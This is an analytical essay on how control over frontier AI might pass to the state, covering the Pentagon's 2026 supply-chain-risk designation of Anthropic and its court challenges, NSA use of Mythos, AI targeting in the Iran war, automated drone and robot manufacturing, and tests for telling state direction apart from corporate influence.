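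Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. In the same post he threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. He was ending the government's business with Anthropic while claiming the power to make it keep supplying the government. Amodei had already offered to help with a handover, so the threat was not tested.

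Soon afterwards Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have covered Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power and runs classified networks for the intelligence agencies. A boycott on that scale could have threatened Anthropic's survival. The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from sensitive Pentagon systems, and a follow-up memorandum gave officials 180 days to remove them.

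On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He was probably using the designation as a bargaining tool, since he is unlikely to have written this to someone he considered a saboteur.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. The cases had opposite outcomes, partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

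One law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco set aside the designation under that law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on military AI, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked, but found that the law did not authorize Hegseth's wider boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

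The other law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law applies even if the vendor has no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

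The courts also viewed Anthropic's technical power differently. Lin emphasized that the company could not reach a model already installed on a military network. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Both points seem right, so Anthropic has a good deal of control over future versions but none over the copy the military already has.

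Lin and the appeals court disagreed more directly about the government's motive. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court said the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The emails show months of bargaining over that term, which supports the appeals court. But Hegseth also tried to stop Anthropic's unrelated business, which supports Lin, because the Pentagon could have replaced Claude without doing that.

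Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that "manipulate" should mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a computer industry association, had backed Anthropic in court, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also objects that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain. The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, because every developer shapes its models through training.

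On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, only one of the two designations stands. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

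Even if the ruling survives, it lets the Pentagon exclude developers but not compel them to build or retrain a model. The harm from exclusion is also uncertain. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But when the same appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it quoted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and noted evidence that the dispute had made the company more popular (text in Reason, 2026). In any case, Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the clause, so by Dahl's measure the Pentagon had shown little power over those two limits.

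### The NSA keeps using Anthropic's models

Part of the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's technology. In April, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos, and one said its use was spreading within the Defense Department (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. That month, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss the government's use of Mythos, and both sides called the meeting productive.

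By May, Wiles had authorized the NSA to continue. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the classified contract the two sides were finalizing would bar the use of Mythos on Americans' data. Officials said the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

The limit restricted the NSA less than it would have restricted the Pentagon. Officials said the spy agencies were comfortable with it because the law already bars them from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad. The contract is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could make an agency give up something it wanted, but better evidence that the government could accept a vendor's written limits when it badly needed the product.

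The NSA's need for the model also complicates The Cairo Review's prediction that the state's position will harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable. In this case the administration had become more flexible. The Cairo Review mentions reports that by early June the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare for hacking them. Dependence gives the vendor bargaining power in the short run, but it also gives officials a reason to look for ways to compel the vendor, so the prediction may still prove right over a longer period.

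Under some agreements, a vendor's engineers also work inside an agency to install and adjust a model. They may see much more of how the agency uses it than their employer does, but secrecy rules prevent them from reporting most of what they see. Their presence is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on use that the company can check.

### What other companies agreed to

Shortly after Trump's order of 27 February, Sam Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement included the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for keeping humans responsible for the use of force, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected both.

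In early May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for classified systems: SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. Until then, Claude had been the only AI tool allowed on those systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

| Agreement | Reported limits on use | Source of the information |
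|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, before the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Court record |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over force | Altman's public statement |
| Seven companies and the Pentagon, May 2026 | Any lawful use | Press reports of the Pentagon's announcement |
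| Anthropic and the NSA, not yet final in May 2026 | No use on Americans' data, and no "any lawful use" clause | Unnamed officials |

The table lists OpenAI under both its own principles and "any lawful use". Those terms are compatible if the principles only repeat what law and policy require. A limit tied to current law and policy can loosen if the law or the Pentagon's policy changes, whereas Anthropic's limits would have stayed in place. Amodei took a similar view in an internal memo that later leaked, dismissing OpenAI's reported protections as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

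Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive on autonomy in weapons, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The memorandum also told agencies to make it easier to adopt models from several vendors quickly, and aimed to ensure that no vendor could cut off the military's access. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that agencies should adapt commercial and open-source technology, and that the systems they use must be "steerable" and "controllable".

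When a military buys AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends to guard against coups, one supplier's refusal to allow a use has less effect. If six suppliers accept a use and the seventh refuses, the military loses very little by doing without the seventh.

Anthropic's punishment may have helped frighten the other companies into accepting "any lawful use", since they signed within about ten weeks of it. But if Hegseth was right when he said on 24 February that other vendors had never shared Anthropic's concerns, most of them might have signed anyway. A company that had publicly insisted on similar limits and then dropped them would be much better evidence that the Pentagon was gaining control.

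### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The war shows how much a military can do with AI without directing what developers build. The Pentagon uses Palantir's Maven system to help choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 Newsweek article, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

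People disagree about who or what was responsible for the strike on the school. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and as of May it had not explained precisely how it used AI to find targets in Iran.

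In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision to strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. It is plausible that he did not know, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users send. Asking would also have carried some risk, because Michael had treated an earlier question about a military operation as a reason to distrust the company.

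Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike, even if the company could have enforced it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans made the final decisions. The limit would not cover a system that only recommends targets, even if the people approving those targets relied heavily on its advice.

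The speed of the campaign raises doubts about how much those people could check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would each have had about 29 minutes per target. That could be enough to confirm a target planners had studied for months, but not to investigate an unfamiliar building with old imagery. Planners may have prepared many targets before the war, so the average does not show how carefully anyone checked the school.

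Maven's use in the war is strong evidence that the military depends on AI, but weak evidence that officers direct its development. The armed forces clearly decided how to use the system, and the developer could neither watch nor stop a particular strike. However, Anthropic still decided how to train its next model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a name that sounds like a new branch of the armed forces. The announcement followed a meeting the week before with leaders of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

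The force is a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This mandate to consult people does not put troops, computers or developers under the force's command.

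Clayton's position as director of national intelligence could still make the task force influential, because the director coordinates the spy agencies, including the NSA. A developer may take a request from Clayton to delay a model more seriously than one from an ordinary adviser. But the announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since presidents create task forces for many reasons. An order letting the task force approve military uses, allocate computing power or set a developer's research priorities would be stronger evidence that control is passing to the state.

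### Who should set the limits

After the April court order, Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The democratic case for this is serious, since neither voters nor Congress can dismiss Amodei if he judges badly about weapons. A commander also needs to know before a battle whether a tool will work, because he or she cannot stop to debate a contract during the fighting.

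Anthropic's supporters reply that refusing to sell something is different from commanding the army. Its lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued in May that a government that dislikes the product can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services also filed a brief on Anthropic's side, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

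Anthropic's limits on military use matter most if existing law permits some of what the company fears, and in that case it also matters who should impose them. If the law already forbids all of it, the limits do little more than inconvenience the military in unclear cases. If AI does the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part, a vendor's refusal could partly replace theirs, but it would depend on the convictions of a few executives, who may change their minds or lose their jobs.

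The Pentagon's argument seems strong against a vendor that would interfere with a model during an operation, which Anthropic could not do on a classified network. It is much weaker against a vendor that states its limits before the sale and offers to help the customer switch. Congress would be the best body to set rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons because its rules would bind the Pentagon and every vendor. Until it does, a developer's ability to keep its limits depends largely on whether anyone else can do the work. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from finding seven other suppliers, but it could set terms for Mythos while the NSA had nothing as good.

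## Automated industrial capacity under state direction

This signpost is a state gaining the power to direct factories that make drones, robots or chips with very little human labour. A military that fully controls an AI model still needs factories to build what the model designs. A nearly unstaffed plant doesn't count if its owner chooses the customers, and neither does a government arsenal with 5,000 workers.

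One test of automation is whether a plant could keep producing for three months without its workers. The period is arbitrary, but setting one helps exclude plants that use robots but still depend on workers. The state directs the plant if officials can decide what it makes or who receives it, even when the owner objects. Being the plant's biggest customer doesn't give a government that control, but using emergency powers to put its own orders first might.

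### Robots, unstaffed lines and factories that build factories

Most factory robots automate a single task, such as welding a car door. People still load parts, repair the robot and do the remaining jobs, so a strike stops production.

An unstaffed line makes a whole product with nobody on the factory floor. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has reportedly run lines for up to 30 days without supervision, with robots assembling other robots. But it still needs people to make many of the parts and build each new line.

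Self-expanding production would make everything the next factory needs, including its robots, machine tools, power supply and buildings. No country has this yet. It would matter more than a single unstaffed production line because its output could be used to build more factories.

### The people who can refuse

A state can control AI models through the companies that make them, but lasting physical power also depends on weapons, vehicles and electricity, which until now have required many people. When right-wing officers seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike and uncooperative officials brought down their government within days.

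Forethought argues that a ruler with enough loyal AI workers could ignore a strike and develop new weapons without employees who might expose the project. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) extends the argument to taxes, saying that a government that lives off automated industry would need its citizens' money as little as some oil-rich governments do now.

Workers can check a state by refusing to work, but this check has often failed, and arms workers under many dictatorships kept working. Partial automation could also weaken it long before factories are empty. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, not counting suppliers' workers. A government could vet that many people, but each remaining technician would have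 more power to halt production. So would the developer of the AI that runs the plant, if the developer could still refuse the state.

### The industrial explosion argument

Researchers at Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can replace human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research would probably lead to an industrial explosion. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides the industrial explosion into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, who could still refuse. In the second, machines reproduce themselves without people, and eventually, in the third, factories build products with atomic precision.

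Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, has estimated the speed of growth from US government data. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI that can do every remote job can also operate machinery. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, including surgery and handling radioactive material, so the hardware mainly lacks a cheap and competent operator.
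2. Today an economy gains little from building more factories than it can staff. The United States therefore consumes about four fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.
3. If factories can also make their own workers, nearly all output can go into new capacity.
4. Government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. From these, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann.

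Physical output would then double roughly every year, even with the production methods of 2017. If the economy reinvested only half its output and consumed the rest, output would double every 20 months.

Robots would probably be cheap enough. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works 24 hours a day and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A robot that worked at half a person's speed for eight hours a day would still pay for itself in about 36 weeks, ignoring repairs and electricity.

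Several bottlenecks would slow the start:

- **Energy.** Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two years to double again.
- **Materials.** Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would have little effect. Oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years at today's costs.
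- **Machine tools.** The machines that make other machines are already scarce, which is one reason the whole economy would need several years for its first doubling.
- **Construction time.** Denain and Rivière put the time to build a factory at 6 to 9 months in China when money is no object, and at two years or more in most Western countries.

Construction time slows the growth of industrial capacity. In a simple model where capacity would double every year if new factories opened instantly, it doubles about every 17 months if each factory takes nine months to open. If each takes two years, capacity doubles every two years, because the factories now opening were started when the economy was half the size. Binder's own estimate of the doubling time, which allows for construction delays, is well under two years.

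The first step of the argument is probably the weakest. Remote-controlled surgery shows that machines can do delicate work, but not that AI will soon do thousands of different factory jobs reliably. In reply to a related objection, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That assumes people can move into the remaining jobs and learn them. Those people could also stop the whole system by refusing to work, so growth could become explosive before workers lost that power.

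### What a doubling time means

The time needed to grow tenfold is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ 10, which is about 3.32.

| Case | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Advantage from a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's fully automated economy | 1 year | 3.3 years | 4 times the output |
| The same economy reinvesting half | 20 months | 5.5 years | 2.3 times |
| A slower expansion | 5 years | 16.6 years | 1.3 times |
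| World stock of factory robots, at 2025's growth rate | 8 years | 27 years | 1.2 times |

A rival has time to notice and respond if capacity doubles every five years. But if it doubles every year, a government that starts level with an opponent and waits two years for better evidence may find that the opponent has four times its output.

Production can have a short doubling time without being automated. According to Denain and Rivière, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Millions of human workers made that growth possible. An observer therefore needs to know how many hours of labour each unit takes as well as how fast output is growing.

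### Robots in China and the United States

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed about nine times as many new robots as the United States.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
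| Change from 2024 | Up 20% | Up 12% |
| Robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 |
| New robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 | About 30 | About 30 |

The last row is a rough calculation that assumes about 120 million manufacturing workers in China and 13 million in the United States. Total installations are a better guide to how much a country can produce, and robots per worker to how much it still depends on people. Neither country is close to unstaffed production. The International Federation of Robotics counted 1,220 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024 even in South Korea, which has the most robots per worker, or about one for every eight workers.

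The federation expects annual installations worldwide to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that pace they would double about every ten years, so the industry is not forecasting an industrial explosion. A sharp and lasting departure from this forecast would be worth investigating.

Nobody seems to publish a regular count of robots used to make other robots. The closest Chinese figure may be robot installations in the metal and machinery industry. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that these rose 44% to 78,700 in 2025, but that industry makes many things besides robots and machine tools.

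The domestic share of parts shows whether a foreign government could stop production. Chinese suppliers provided 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, slightly less than the year before, because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster. For humanoid robots, the scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's output of these would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, compared with the 16,000 made in 2025. Japanese companies have long led this market and Chinese manufacturers are expanding quickly in it, so a fully automated American robot factory could still depend on Asian suppliers.

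Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced 16 million drones in 2025 and that output doubles about every 33 months, but their total includes civilian models. American production is much smaller than Ukraine's. In July the Pentagon official in charge of building up the US industry said the effort was still in its earliest and hardest phase, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). Ukraine's expansion began in small workshops, so rapid growth in drone output is especially weak evidence of automation.

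The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a Chinese five-year plan that puts robotics at the centre of industry and directs AI research towards physical uses. A national plan can steer investment without letting officials choose what a particular factory makes, so it does not meet the definition by itself.

### Who builds the drones, and who decides where they go

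Anduril, an American weapons company, builds the Fury, an autonomous combat jet, by hand at its Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) quotes the production head, John Malone, describing the line as "definitely automation-free to start". Malone, who had worked at Tesla, told reporters that trying to automate everything had threatened Tesla's Model 3 production, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). Anduril may add robots later for painting and for moving aircraft between stations.

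Each Fury passes through 22 workstations and spends five days at each when the plant runs one shift. A full line would therefore finish an aircraft every five working days, or about 50 a year. With 40-hour weeks, final assembly would take 1,200 hours of labour per aircraft if the launch team of about 30 people could sustain that rate, or 10,000 hours if it took 250 people. Neither figure includes suppliers' work on the engine and many other parts.

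Anduril plans to raise output to 150 a year by adding shifts, which means hiring people. *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (J News Network, 2026) reports that the plant had more than 300 employees by October. Anduril had planned for 250 by the end of the year and eventually wants 4,000. Tripling output later with the same staff would be much better evidence of automation.

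The US government has considerable influence over what happens to these aircraft. In June the Air Force gave production contracts to Anduril and its competitor General Atomics (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). It wants roughly 1,000 such drones in total, and by summer 2027 it will choose the main supplier of their autonomy software, the AI that flies them (Smith, 2026, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts*). Even so, Anduril owns the plant and could presumably decline a future contract. Anduril won't say how many aircraft it will build, to avoid revealing classified orders (Axios, 2026, *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production*), so outsiders can't easily tell how much of its output the government has already claimed.

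Anduril also plans a $3.7 billion, "highly automated" operation to make submarine parts under a $2.9 billion Navy contract, according to American Machinist's *Anduril's Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026). "Highly automated" could mean anything from a few robotic welders to an almost empty building. Once production starts, labour hours per part would show how automated the operation is.

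The US Army has more direct command over its own factories, because it can decide what they make without persuading a private owner. *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025) explains that the Army's SkyFoundry programme is turning depots and arsenals that once made tank parts and artillery shells into a network of drone factories. But government ownership doesn't show that the factories are automated, and the programme also needs outside suppliers. In September, *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push* (Demarest, 2026) reported a deal for the magnets used in drone motors.

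Neither Arsenal-1 nor SkyFoundry meets the definition on this evidence. Arsenal-1 belongs to a private company, Anduril, and depends on manual labour. The Army controls its depots but has not shown that they could run without their workers.

### After the models, before the arsenal

In the United States, this signpost would probably appear after control of AI had already passed to the state. A state that took over a developer could use the developer's models within days, but would then need to design, build and equip factories. Anduril's Arsenal-1 plant produced its first Fury drone 18 months after the company announced the site, according to WYSU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026), even though Anduril deliberately avoided complicated machinery there. Converting an existing car plant could be faster, since Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit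 in the United States would take 6 to 10 months.

The same signpost could still give early warning of what the state will be able to do with the AI it controls. Suppose a government takes control of the models today, opens its first self-expanding factories in two years and doubles their capacity every year after that. Capacity would reach ten times its initial level about 5.3 years from now, so anyone who noticed the opening would have about 3.3 years' warning. Large orders for machine tools and new power connections might reveal the plan even earlier.

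The order could be different in China, where the state already steers both AI developers and industry and has far more robots to build on. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. If so, automated production under state direction could appear before that state had the best models, and would be weak evidence that control of its developers had recently changed.

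As a rough guess, rising robot sales have a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that control of AI is passing to the state, since companies buy robots to save money. A highly automated weapons plant that sells mainly to the military might have a ratio of 1.5. In a country like the United States, the ratio could be nearer 10 if officials allocate the output of a production system that can expand itself, because they would find it hard to direct such a system without also controlling the AI that runs it.

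## Telling a transfer to the state from influence over the state

Nearly every signpost described so far involves a company and a government growing closer, but closeness alone does not show which is in charge. Control has passed to the state only if the state is directing the company. The company may instead be steering the state, for example by drafting rules that officials adopt. Or a few people with positions or money on both sides may be using the company and the state together, at the expense of other shareholders, other agencies and the public.

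### Four tests

| Test | The state directs the company | The company steers the state | An inside group uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave way in a dispute? | The company dropped something it wanted | Officials dropped something they wanted | The two sides rarely clash, and people outside the group lose |
| Who can end the relationship at lower cost? | The state | The company | Members of the group need each other more than the institutions do |
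| Who writes the rules? | Officials, over the company's objections | The company, whose draft officials adopt | Members of the group, often with unpublished exceptions |
| Whose people answer to whom? | Executives need officials' approval to keep their posts | Officials depend on the company for money or future jobs | The same people have power or wealth on both sides |

An open dispute between a developer and the state is the best evidence of who controls a decision, but only for that decision. In May 2026 the NSA was preparing to accept Anthropic's ban on using Mythos on Americans' data. In June Anthropic withdrew two models because the Commerce Department ordered it to. Anthropic had some power over the terms of a contract in the same weeks that the state overruled it on releases.

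How hard it is for each side to leave explains part of the difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that senior NSA officials argued it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems without Mythos, and that one recently departed official called giving it up "unilateral disarmament". The government therefore could not easily stop being Anthropic's customer. This test works better for contracts than for regulation, because Anthropic remains subject to American law unless it moves abroad.

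Officials normally consult the industry they regulate, so it is hard to establish who wrote a rule. Comparing drafts can help. The draft of the June executive order set an early-access period of 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order set 30. That suggests companies had real influence over the period, unless officials had started high to leave room for bargaining.

### Executives in Army uniform

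In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) described them as part-time senior advisers. Three more executives joined a year later.

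When technology executives swear an oath to the Army as reservists, they answer to Army superiors while on duty, but the Army gains no say over what their companies build. Members of the second group signed eight-year reserve contracts that require at least 112 hours of service a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). That is about 5% of a full-time working year.

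Commissioning tech executives as Army officers more plausibly gives their companies influence over the state than the reverse. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the first four executives commissioned would not step aside from business dealings with the Pentagon, though an Army spokesman said they would make no purchasing decisions. MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political group, soon asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. By June 2026 the Army said recusal was mandatory in any matter affecting the officers' financial interests, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

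Recusal is easier to apply to a particular contract than to general advice. The first cohort of tech executives influenced the Army's analysis of munitions supply chains and its strategies for autonomous systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). A strategy that calls for more data analysis could help Palantir without naming it. Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million. A 1% rise in their value would add about $2 million, or 200 times the roughly $10,000 a year that a part-time officer of this rank earns. Sankar has pledged to donate the Army pay.

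On this evidence, Detachment 201 would be about as likely to exist whether or not the state controlled AI developers, so its existence is little or no evidence of state control. If officers ordered one of these executives to change a product, that would be much stronger evidence.

### Former officials and future ones

In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, the recently retired director of the NSA, to its board. The Cairo Review lists the appointment among events reinforcing a Chinese belief that American AI is becoming a strategic weapons project. But a retired director no longer takes orders from the agency, and OpenAI gains someone who understands security and has contacts in Washington. The appointment would be evidence of state direction if the government had chosen Nakasone, could remove him, or received reports from him about the company's plans, but nothing on the public record shows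 any of these.

People also move from companies into government. In 2025 President Trump nominated Michael Obadal, an executive at the weapons company Anduril, for the second most powerful post in the Army. The Intercept (2025) reported that Obadal said he would keep Anduril stock he valued at $250,000 to $500,000. In November 2026 Trump nominated Palantir's security chief, Michael LoSapio, to lead the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. These nominations are better evidence of company influence than of state direction.

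They could also help an inside group, and telling the two apart requires knowing who benefits. Gains to the whole company point to ordinary influence, while benefits to particular officials or their families make an inside group more likely. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026) asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine whether companies affiliated with Trump had profited from defence contracts. The letter is a request for a review, not a finding, and evidence that these companies received better terms than similar bidders would make the case for an inside group much stronger.

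### Companies that ask for rules

Frontier developers have asked for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. If Congress granted such a request, the state would gain a decision right, but in a form that might suit the company.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. For example, a $50 million licence would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but would cost a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue half of it.

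A rule that a company requested is better evidence of state direction if it stops that company from doing something it wants to do. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. A developer could support that provision without giving up any decision about its models.

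Antitrust waivers are harder to classify. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, so developers that want to slow down together may need the government's permission. A waiver by itself gives companies more freedom. It becomes a way for the state to direct them if officials attach conditions they would otherwise refuse, or force the agreement on a developer that wants to stay out.

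The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 combined company influence with state power. Trade associations drafted most of the industry codes, which the act exempted from antitrust law, but the president could also impose a code. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935.

### Cloud providers that report on rivals

Amazon, whose researchers found the flaw that led to the suspension of Fable 5, also sells its own AI models. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators", sharing effective control over releases with developers and governments.

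A company that reports a flaw in a competitor's model may be trying to get the model banned. This is less likely of Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024 and earns money from Anthropic's use of its cloud (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). Amazon's motive is not publicly known, but the Commerce Department issued the order, so the episode is still evidence of state power over releases.

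A pattern of reports would reveal more than a single report. If a cloud company reported flaws in rivals' models but not similar flaws in its own, it would probably be using the state against competitors. If officials required every cloud company to report flaws and to cut off models on request, the state would gain a way to control developers without dealing with them directly.

### Which part of the state gains

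A decision that leaves a developer can end up in very different parts of the government.

| Who decides | Main checks in the United States | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian regulator | Published rules, court review, open budget hearings | Rules, and reasons for many decisions |
| Intelligence agency | Closed hearings in Congress, an inspector general | Very little |
| Armed forces | Procurement law, the chain of command, congressional committees | Budgets and large contracts |
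| President's inner circle | Elections, impeachment, some lawsuits | Announcements and leaks |

These are only tendencies. The June directive against Anthropic came from a civilian department, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. The president's inner circle is especially hard to check because the Senate doesn't confirm most White House aides and the freedom-of-information law doesn't cover the closest advisers.

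CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, lost influence to other parts of the government in 2026. According to NIST (2026), its parent agency, CAISI was still bringing together testers from across the government in early May, and developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Within days, CAISI took down a page announcing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Lawfare cites a Washington Post report that the White House had been sensitive about the page, and that people described a "knife fight" between Commerce and national security aides.

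The June executive order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA only to consult the Commerce Department about the new classified tests, according to the text published by the White House. CISA was poorly placed to use its share of this authority. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. So the NSA was probably the strongest technical agency of the three.

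CAISI also lost two leaders. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. Representative Ro Khanna listed these departures in a letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also mentions a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart, so the June halt to CAISI's publications was not total.

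Security agencies did not gain everything that CAISI lost. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension but to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and several business leaders. If that is right, the president's inner circle gained power, and some companies may have influenced it.

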